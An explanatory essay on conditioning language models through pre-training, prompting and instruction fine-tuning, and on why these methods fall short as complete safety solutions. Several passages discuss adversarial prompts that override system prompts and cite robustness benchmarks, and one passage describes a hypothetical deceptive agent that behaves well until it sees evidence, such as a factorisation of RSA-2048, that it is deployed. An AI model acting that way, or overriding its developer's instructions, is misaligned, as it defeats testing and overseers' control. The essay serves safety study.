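# Conditioning generative models through pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting, and why it is not a complete safety solution

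## What conditioning a language model means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Conditioning the model means drawing text only, or mainly, from the part of its probability distribution where the text meets some requirement, such as starting with certain words or not being abusive. Much of what developers do to turn a raw model into a usable assistant is at least roughly conditioning, including writing prompts, training on example answers and training to increase a score. Whether conditioning can also make a model safe depends first on what the model learned beforehand.

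### Tokens and the model distribution

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers still use it, for example in the experiments in *Modular TTT* (2026). Tokens need not match letters or syllables. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D/EEP/SEE/K, and suggest that this is one reason a model that writes fluent prose can miscount the Ds in that word.

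Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) · π(end | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here π is the model distribution, x is a text of n tokens, the bar means "given", and the last factor is the probability that the text stops there. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) also defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens, and adds that most leading models have this factorised form.

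Suppose a model assigns probability 0.02 to a review opening with "Great", 0.05 to "soup" coming next, and 0.1 to the review ending there. The review "Great soup" then has probability 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. To write a review, the model draws a first token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next token, and repeats until it draws the end marker.

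### What pre-training teaches

Pre-training is the stage that produces these probabilities. Starting from random parameters (the numbers inside the model), an optimisation program adjusts them so that the text of a very large corpus becomes as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the next-token loss, which for a single text is

loss(x) = −log π(x₁) − log π(x₂ | x₁) − … − log π(end | x₁, …, xₙ)

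averaged over the corpus. With natural logarithms, "Great soup" costs 3.91 + 3.00 + 2.30 = 9.21. *PretrainRL* (2026) still describes next-token prediction as the predominant pre-training objective. The scale has grown a great deal: the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI pre-trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI also added a smaller loss term for predicting tokens further ahead, a technique known as multi-token prediction. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), DeepSeek's version of the technique preserves token-by-token generation, so the factorisation above still holds.

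Nothing in the formula refers to truth, usefulness or harm. In a corpus of 1,000 restaurant reviews, for example, 700 might be neutral, 200 kind and 100 abusive. If we count only which kind of review the model produces, the loss is lowest, at 0.80 per review, for a model that reproduces these proportions exactly. A politer model that gives abuse a probability of only 0.1%, and splits the rest between neutral and kind reviews in the original 7:2 ratio, has a loss of 1.17, so pre-training would push it back towards abuse. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about real corpora, since a model trained to imitate internet text is also trained to imitate its falsehoods, insults, leaked personal details and buggy code.

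Truth is a more complicated case than abuse, because true statements tend to agree with one another and errors often do not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution against all the wrong ones that his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, which Krestnikov reads as no preference. There was a slight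 preference for the correct solution over one differently built false rule, for reasons he could not identify. These are small models trained on synthetic mathematics, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial systems, but the result suggests that a next-token predictor learns a sufficiently consistent error as it would any other pattern in the text.

A model can nonetheless lower its loss by keeping track of whether a text is truthful. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses texts that contain two factual statements, which are either both true or both filled in at random. Suppose half the texts are true and each blank has 100 possible fillings. A model that ignores the first statement can give the correct second statement a probability of 0.505. If the model instead checks the first statement against what it has memorised and finds it correct,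 the text is almost certainly one of the true ones, and the probability of a correct second statement rises to about 0.99. If the first statement is wrong, the probability falls to 0.01, because the second is random too. So a pre-trained model may well carry an internal signal for truth, which it uses to make true continuations more likely after true text and false ones more likely after false text.

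Cleaning the corpus would not be enough to remove false output. Pre-training data carry no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the work of Kalai and colleagues, points out; the model is trained on examples of fluent text and has to approximate their overall distribution. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted this way will produce some errors even if every sentence in its corpus is true. Their proof uses the model to classify a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, counting a text as "valid" if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid texts and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Birthdays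 are the standard example, since no pattern in the data predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to base models, which have only been pre-trained. A system that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can avoid such errors, but its output then no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

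### Restricting the distribution

Conditioning starts from a finished model distribution. Let c(x) be a condition, a statement about a text x that is either true or false of it, such as "x is not abusive". The conditioned distribution is

π(x | c(x)) = π(x) / Z if x meets the condition, and 0 if it does not

where Z is the total probability that the model gives to texts meeting the condition. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again.

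In the review example, Z is 0.9. Conditioning on "not abusive" removes the 100 abusive reviews and leaves 900, of which 77.8% are neutral (700/900) and 22.2% are kind (200/900). The ratio of neutral to kind reviews stays at 3.5 to 1. Exact conditioning is the only method that keeps the relative probabilities of everything that satisfies the condition, according to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025).

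Conditioning teaches the model nothing new about restaurants or about why people find some reviews hurtful. It also cannot make the model produce a text that had probability zero before. If the neutral reviews in the corpus all gave the wrong opening hours, the conditioned model would give wrong hours somewhat more often than the original did, because neutral reviews are a larger share of its output.

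A condition can also be a matter of degree. *Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation for Discrete Masked Models* (2024), a paper on models that fill in blanks in any order, covers both strict and graded conditions with one formula, which multiplies each text's probability by a non-negative weight r(x) and rescales. Weights of 1 for allowed texts and 0 for all others give the strict condition. Weights of 1 for neutral reviews, 3 for kind ones and 0.1 for abusive ones give 53.4% neutral, 45.8% kind and 0.8% abusive reviews, so abuse becomes rare but remains possible.

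Writing down the conditioned distribution is much easier than sampling from it. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates texts until one meets the condition and discards the rest. This takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts for the reviews, but a million for a condition that only one text in a million meets.

Sampling token by token does not avoid the difficulty, because the right probability for the first token depends on how the text is likely to end. Suppose half of all reviews open with "The waiter" and half with "The soup", and that 18% of the first group turn abusive but only 2% of the second. Among reviews that are not abusive, the correct share for "The waiter" is 0.5 × 0.82 / 0.9, or 45.6%. A filter that only blocks rude words as they appear would leave it at 50%, since neither opening is rude. In general, computing the correct share requires summing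 over every possible continuation, and *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* describes such exact sampling as generally intractable. Practical methods therefore approximate the conditioned distribution, which introduces error even when the condition itself is sound.

### Learning a distribution and choosing from it

Learning the distribution of text is different from controlling which part of it the output comes from, though people often confuse the two. A model can be excellent at the first and poor at the second. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) noted early on that large models imitated natural language well enough to produce realistic text, but that it remained difficult to control which regions of the distribution they generated from.

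*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same division to AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refine one of them, the Assistant. Some evidence for this comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions appear very early in pre-training, and that vectors taken from a base model still steer the finished assistant built on it. The study covers only four personas in two families of open models. In one family, vectors for "evil" from earlier checkpoints had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

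In this view, training an assistant is more like selecting a character the pre-trained model can already produce than teaching it a new one. The distinction is less clear in practice, because further training changes the same parameters that pre-training set and can also refine a character or add a skill. The safety concern is that training a model to sample from one part of its distribution does not in itself remove the unwanted parts.

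Developers can condition a language model through its prompt, fine-tuning or pre-training data. A prompt supplies the opening of a document, which the model then continues. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on example responses or against a score, to make the wanted kind of output more likely. Developers can also put a label such as "good" or "bad" before each passage in the pre-training data, then use that label later to request text of that kind.

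### Three demands on a complete safety solution

These methods are useful for making bad output rarer, but any one of them would have to meet three requirements to be a complete safety solution.

The condition imposed has to be the one intended. Suppose that 50 of the 700 "neutral" reviews contain veiled insults that the person sorting them missed. Conditioning on "not abusive" then means, in effect, conditioning on "not noticed as abusive". The share of insulting reviews, open or veiled, falls from 15% to 5.6%, but the share of veiled insults rises from 5.0% to 5.6% because only the openly abusive reviews were removed.

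The condition also has to hold on hostile or unforeseen inputs. Results on ordinary reviews are weak evidence of how a model will respond to an adversarial prompt, one designed to make it behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Korbak and colleagues searched for such prompts over successive rounds, and counted a model as more robust if its output got worse more slowly from round to round. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show that a condition holds for every input.

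Finally, the condition has to hold where people cannot check the output. Anyone can tell whether a restaurant review is openly abusive, but far fewer people can tell whether a long mathematical proof is sound, and perhaps nobody can tell whether a plan from a system more capable than its overseers has a harmful side effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use predictive models without a solution to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has represented about the world even when nobody can verify the report. The paper describes careful conditioning as a significant opportunity, but warns that it raises safety problems that could prove fatal.

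## What a prompt can and cannot specify

A prompt is the simplest condition to put on a language model. It fixes certain tokens of the text, usually the first ones, and the model writes the rest. When the fixed tokens come first, sampling needs no special method, because the model already generates text from left to right. Requiring a text to end with "happily ever after" also fixes particular tokens, but it is much harder to impose, because the ending affects the correct probability of every earlier word.

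In the restaurant example, the prompt "The soup" cuts abuse from 10% to 2% without mentioning abuse, and "The waiter" raises it to 18%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases.

### Context as evidence about the source

A pre-training corpus mixes many kinds of document, and a model that predicts well has to infer from the context which kind it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over possible sources, with Wikipedia and Reddit as their example:

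p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, source) · p(source | context)

The first factor is the probability of the next token in a text from that source. The second is the probability, given everything written so far, that the text comes from that source.

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from either of two sources, and each sentence of the prompt is four times as likely under the second. The odds in favor of the second source are 4 to 1 after one sentence, 16 to 1 after two, and 64 to 1 after three, which is a probability of 98.5%. If the next sentence is rude 1% of the time in the first source and 30% of the time in the second, the chance of rudeness rises from 15.5% with no prompt to 29.6% after three sentences. A low starting probability offers limited protection, because even if the second source makes up only 1% of the corpus, three such sentences raise its probability to 39%,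 and five raise it to 91%.

The estimate of the source therefore "belongs to whoever writes the context", as Castillo and colleagues put it. This suits a developer who writes the whole prompt, but it is a weakness that adversarial prompts exploit when other people can add text.

In theory, models should behave roughly like this. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the predictor with the lowest expected next-token loss on a mixture of sources weights the sources by Bayes' rule, as the formula does. Real models only approximate this predictor, because their size and training data are limited and some inputs are unlike anything in training. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) also raises the possibility that a model settles on one explanation of the context instead of averaging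 over several, in which case its behaviour could change suddenly as the context grows.

A "source" here can be an author, a genre, a task or a state of the world. The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike. A weak model would imitate the style of a news broadcast, while a strong one would also account for how society would have changed by then and when communications would fail before the impact.

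### Few-shot examples and system prompts

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) treat the examples as evidence about a shared hidden concept. During pre-training, a model has to infer what a document is about in order to continue it coherently, and the same inference can identify the task in a few-shot prompt. Small networks that they trained on synthetic documents with hidden concepts learned from examples in the prompt. The networks also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and sometimes performing better with no examples than with a few.

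Unusual examples of a task can be better evidence for it than typical ones. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Six heads and four tails, a typical result of ten flips, favour this coin over a fair one by only 1.2 to 1. Ten heads in a row favour it by 6.2 to 1, although the coin rarely produces such a run. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied small predictors of binary sequences and found that demonstrations of the target task can be surprisingly poor prompts. The best prompts were often unintuitive, but made more sense given knowledge of the pre-training distribution, which people who write prompts for commercial models usually lack.

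A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation. Its instructions are meant to apply throughout and to override any later message that conflicts with them. In the mixture formula, a system prompt is just more context, which a user could outweigh by writing enough text that points the other way. Developers therefore train assistants to give the system prompt priority. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares this priority to privileges in computing, but stresses that it is learned from training, not programmed in directly, so it is open to accidental errors and manipulation.

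### Conditions that fixed tokens cannot state

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argues that many useful conditions cannot be turned into prompts. Two of his examples are that people will rate the text as positive in sentiment and that the text never involves violence. A prompt can require a story to begin with certain words, but a violent story and a peaceful one can begin with the same words.

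Jermyn claimed that prompting alone, without filtering the output, cannot impose some conditions that fine-tuning can. One objection is that a prompt can describe the desired condition. Jermyn had also listed text that contains a valid chess game as an example, and a commenter pointed out that a prompt announcing a chess game and giving its first move would do fairly well. Jermyn conceded that chess was a poor example but kept the one about violence.

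Describing the desired text in a prompt gives a base model strong but imperfect evidence about what follows. Suppose that 30% of all stories contain violence, but only 2% of those that open with "This story contains no violence" do. Adding that sentence to the prompt then cuts violence to 2%, which may be good enough for many purposes. But the prompt conditions the model on the story opening with that sentence, not on its being nonviolent. In the remaining 2% of stories, the opening was mistaken or ironic, and a better predictor would reproduce these stories more faithfully.

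Another commenter raised an objection based on soft prompts. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that an optimisation program adjusts directly, so they need not match any token in the vocabulary. The commenter cited a result that soft prompts match fine-tuning on large models, and suggested that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning might reflect how badly people write prompts. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports that soft prompts work well on large models and less well on small ones. Jermyn replied that a soft prompt does not specify a particular value for any token, and that adjusting one by optimisation is much closer to fine-tuning. The survey also describes the meaning of learned prompts as poorly understood, which lends his reply some support.

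Genewein and colleagues compared the methods on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained networks on sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely, then looked for a six-item prefix to make a network predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads. An ideal predictor trained this way estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Six flips with no heads give 12.5% and six flips with one head give 25%, so no prompt of six actual flips gives exactly 20%. The best soft prompt, which used tuned input vectors instead of actual flips, reached optimal performance.

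The second target was a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from one with an 80% chance. No prefix of either kind reached optimal performance, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors. In theory, this is because observed flips narrow the predictor's estimate towards a single bias, though the argument strictly covers only real tokens. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails shifts the estimate towards a fair coin, which matches neither coin in the mixture. Retraining all of a network's parameters succeeded. Genewein and colleagues also argue that an ideal predictor cannot be prompted to perform a task substantially different from everything in its pre-training.

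These networks had a single main layer and a two-symbol vocabulary, so the failure on the mixture may not carry over to a commercial model. Theory doesn't settle this either. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that a single transformer layer with fixed parameters cannot memorise some datasets with any soft prompt, however long. They also prove that some sufficiently powerful transformer can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right soft prompt. Jermyn's distinction therefore holds for ordinary tokens, but how much a large model loses when developers can change only its prompt is still an empirical question.

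### Conditions that are hard to satisfy

Some conditions are easy to state but very hard to meet. Jermyn's example is a text that begins with the factorisation of a large composite number. It is easy to write a prompt asking for a number's prime factors, and a computer can check the answer by multiplication. Texts that meet the condition exist, and the model may give them a probability above zero. But a model that guesses a particular 100-digit factor at random, digit by digit, succeeds about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Clearer wording would not help, because the hard part is finding the factors.

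This limit also affects safety tests. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a deceptive agent, simulated by a model, that behaves well until it sees evidence that its output will affect the real world. The factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored, could serve as such evidence. Testers who do not have the factors cannot put them into a prompt. They could write that a character knows the factors, but the essay warns that an agent fooled in this way might reason differently about other things.

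When a condition is hard to put into a prompt but easy to check, developers can use rejection sampling instead. A condition of probability Z takes 1/Z attempts on average, but it can take many more. If one text in a thousand passes, a 99% chance of getting at least one requires 4,603 attempts, and as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes, no number of attempts guarantees success.

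Filtering discards a larger share of texts when the texts are longer. If each page of a novel has an independent 1% chance of containing violence, only 4.9% of 300-page novels have none, and the filter discards about 19 complete novels for every one it keeps. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) relates this rate to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of the filtered distribution from the original equals −log Z, where Z is the fraction of the original distribution's texts that meet the condition. If one text in a million meets it, the divergence is 13.8 with natural logarithms, and each further tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3.

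Developers can save some of this work when a program can detect failure before the text is complete. Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would make the requirement impossible to meet, which is fast but distorts the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids the distortion by recording openings that have proved invalid and subtracting their probability from later draws. The samples still follow the exact conditioned distribution, and the acceptance rate never falls as the record grows. The method suits requirements such as valid program syntax. For a requirement about violence, someone has to supply a checker, and filtering then conditions on the checker's verdict.

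### How reliably models obey system prompts

Developers mostly state their conditions in a system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Newer models follow system prompts much better than older ones, though results depend heavily on the test.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models passed 96.6% of tests when the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, and 84.6% when the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. On these conflicts, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. A ban on every use of tools, such as search or email, held in only 53.2% of cases. On a shared set of direct requests to break a rule, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average from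 78.3% to 93.2%.

Further training can help too. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different priority. Its score on a separate set of conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 84% to 95%, though its ordinary chat answers beat those of an older model slightly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship scored 99.99% on its own tests of users trying to override higher-priority instructions. Those tests come from the same automated attack programme that OpenAI uses in training, so other attacks may succeed more often. Even at 99.99%, a million comparable attempts would produce about 100 failures.

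Models also break rules when given many of them, even if no user is trying to make them do so. Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, and as the number of rules grew, the pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found that none of five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, followed every rule in any response when there were 80. This measure is strict, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of responses. But breaking even one safety rule may be enough to cause harm.

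Long conversations cause similar problems. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, kept 88.7% of the active constraints in its first reply and 65.3% in its eighth. Telling the model to write out the current constraints before each answer made the results worse. *ContextEcho* (2026) finds that newer and much larger models can also drift from their usual assistant manner after long coding sessions, and that some then follow required output formats less well. The mixture formula suggests this may happen because the system prompt stays the same length while other evidence accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a related hypothesis that the model's attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows.

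Some apparent disobedience comes from unclear instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models in a simulation where they managed a budget and investments. GPT-5-Mini strayed from its goal under a vague system prompt but followed it consistently once the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to be used. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all. Detailed prompts can also suppress unwanted behaviors that a model picked up in fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that adding Anthropic's published system prompts to Claude models made such failures much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them.

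## Instruction fine-tuning on example prompts and responses

A system prompt works well only on a model that has learned to follow instructions. Models learn this mainly through instruction fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a base model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. This training changes the model's parameters, so the learned behavior carries over to new conversations even when the prompt doesn't describe it.

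### The procedure step by step

The developer starts by collecting prompts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, some prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the others, along with the example responses (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Many developers now have another model generate the responses instead.

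A program then wraps each pair in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The same template surrounds users' messages after deployment, so its markers become strong evidence that an assistant's reply comes next. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new token to mark the end of each turn, because the existing end-of-text token might already have meant something else to the pre-trained model.

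Next comes the loss. For a wrapped prompt x and a response y of n tokens, it is

loss(x, y) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(end | x, y₁, …, yₙ)

Instruction fine-tuning usually uses the pre-training loss without the terms for the prompt's tokens. Developers leave those terms out because they want the model to answer users' questions, not write them.

Suppose the prompt is "Which soup should I order on a cold day?" and the example response is "Try the lentil soup". If we treat each word as one token, a base model might give "Try" a probability of 0.01, "the" 0.4, "lentil" 0.02, "soup" 0.8 and the end marker 0.5, for a loss of 10.35. An optimisation program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many updates on many pairs, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.7, 0.1,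 0.95 and 0.95, which would reduce the loss to 3.97.

The loss falls only when these exact tokens become more probable. "Order the lentil soup" is equally good advice, but "Order" tends to become less probable as the first word when "Try" becomes more probable. The loss would also be the same if the restaurant had no lentil soup.

A lower loss does not always mean better responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with more training, so they made 16 passes. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of measure and the quality of responses, and chose between versions of their model by hand.

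The average loss over many examples is lowest when the model's responses to each prompt follow the same distribution as the writers' responses. Fine-tuning therefore resembles conditioning on "a careful contractor wrote this reply". But exact conditioning only reweights texts the model can already produce, whereas fine-tuning pushes the model towards the examples even where the base model gave them almost no probability.

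### Continuing a question and answering it

A question can begin many kinds of document, and a base model may continue it as any of them. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, a short Python program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, though not quite correctly. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story.

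Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, but they did not select the outputs. GPT-3 could sometimes answer, and it answered the Python question about half the time. The InstructGPT replies came from the finished model, which had also been trained on human preferences, so instruction fine-tuning alone may not explain the whole difference.

### From FLAN to Dolci-Instruct

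Early instruction fine-tuning used existing research datasets. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) rephrased the tasks in more than 60 of them as instructions, such as "Translate 'how are you' into Chinese", and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them to produce FLAN. The researchers withheld whole groups of related tasks from training to test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general. Without any solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

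InstructGPT's first stage used demonstrations closer to what customers wanted. It had only about 13,000 training prompts, and fine-tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Human raters preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a well-chosen few-shot prompt. The best-known InstructGPT results are for the final model, after preference training, which raters preferred to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time.

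Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data. Raters preferred this version to the one trained on contractors' demonstrations in only 29.8% of comparisons. One likely reason is that research datasets favour classification and question answering, which are easy to score, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

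A good result on one measure could also hide a failure on another. When given the openings of toxic texts to continue, the model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic version, but raters liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of the continuations were very short or degenerate.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a far larger open mixture, Dolci-Instruct, which has 2,152,112 prompts with responses. Logic and reasoning problems make up 21.9% of it, general chat and precise instructions 20.7%, and coding 15.3%. It also includes 89,981 examples from FLAN. Language models wrote many of the responses, and the developers replaced older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused the data unchanged.

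Three datasets in the mixture concern safety, and together they contain 110,295 prompts, 5.1% of the total. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used the same mixture, gives a figure of 150,000, which would be about 7%. It also notes that these prompts mostly concern misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous capabilities. They have much less to do with AI systems deceiving their overseers or seeking power, so a model could learn every example well and still have had little training on those risks.

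Adding safety data can lower a model's benchmark scores. In trials on an earlier Olmo model, adding safety examples to a base mixture of 100,000 examples lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, and a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding examples of following precise instructions lowered the coding score nearly as much, but raised the average to 30.7.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 92.1 on safety tests after instruction fine-tuning and 89.5 after the later stages of preference and reward training. Over the same later stages, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.7 to 67.8. Imitating example responses was enough for a high score on these safety tests, but the model needed the later training to reach its best mathematics score.

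### How much the training changes

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, instruction fine-tuning is close to conditioning on a style.

To test it, they fine-tuned LIMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 examples, 750 from online forums and how-to articles and the rest mostly written by the researchers. On 300 prompts, human raters preferred LIMA to a similar model trained on 52,000 examples, and judged LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

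Just 13 of LIMA's training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. A small set of refusals can evidently teach a model to refuse, but it gives little assurance about how the model will handle requests unlike the examples.

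A method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged also supports the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier method, URIAL, which gets a base model to follow instructions through a carefully designed prompt containing an explanation of the task and a few examples. Researchers have also compared base models with their chat-tuned versions token by token. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises this work as finding that much of the difference lies in a narrow range of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning abilities may not be as superficial.

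*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides similar evidence about reasoning. It tried to reproduce the effects of alignment training by changing only a model's final layer, which turns its internal activity into token probabilities. This was enough for safety and removing toxic language, but the model still fell short of the aligned model on school mathematics and a test of truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a base model may already contain knowledge that a change to the final layer cannot bring out, so the gap does not show that later training supplied it.

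They also note that earlier critics had found performance still rising with more fine-tuning, although the hypothesis seemed to predict that it would level off quickly. In their view, the two sides meant different things by "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. Such a program can contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a set of parameter changes.

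By this measure, adaptation often takes very little information. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Even the largest programs brought little further improvement.

The same study shows that full post-training, which includes instruction fine-tuning and later stages, does more than select a style. The best mathematics score the researchers could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it. Some of this gain may come from practice material for the test in the post-training data. Post-training also meant that a much shorter program could bring out a model's ability. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about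 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference.

These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which most knowledge comes from pre-training and later training strongly affects how well the model uses it. A change that takes little information to describe can still matter a great deal, since one bit is enough to specify whether a model complies with a dangerous request or refuses it. Training on the same examples also doesn't make different base models alike. Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models whose pre-training data described AI systems differently, and differences in the models' choices persisted.

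### Facts that are new to the model

Instruction data often contain facts that the base model never learned. The base model gives example responses containing these facts almost no probability, so fine-tuning trains it to produce responses that conditioning could not elicit. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such examples affects a model.

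The researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question 170 times, using ten different few-shot prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

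The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions was highest, after five to ten passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. If training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything, its answers to other questions got worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

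accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. In the actual runs with this mixture, accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

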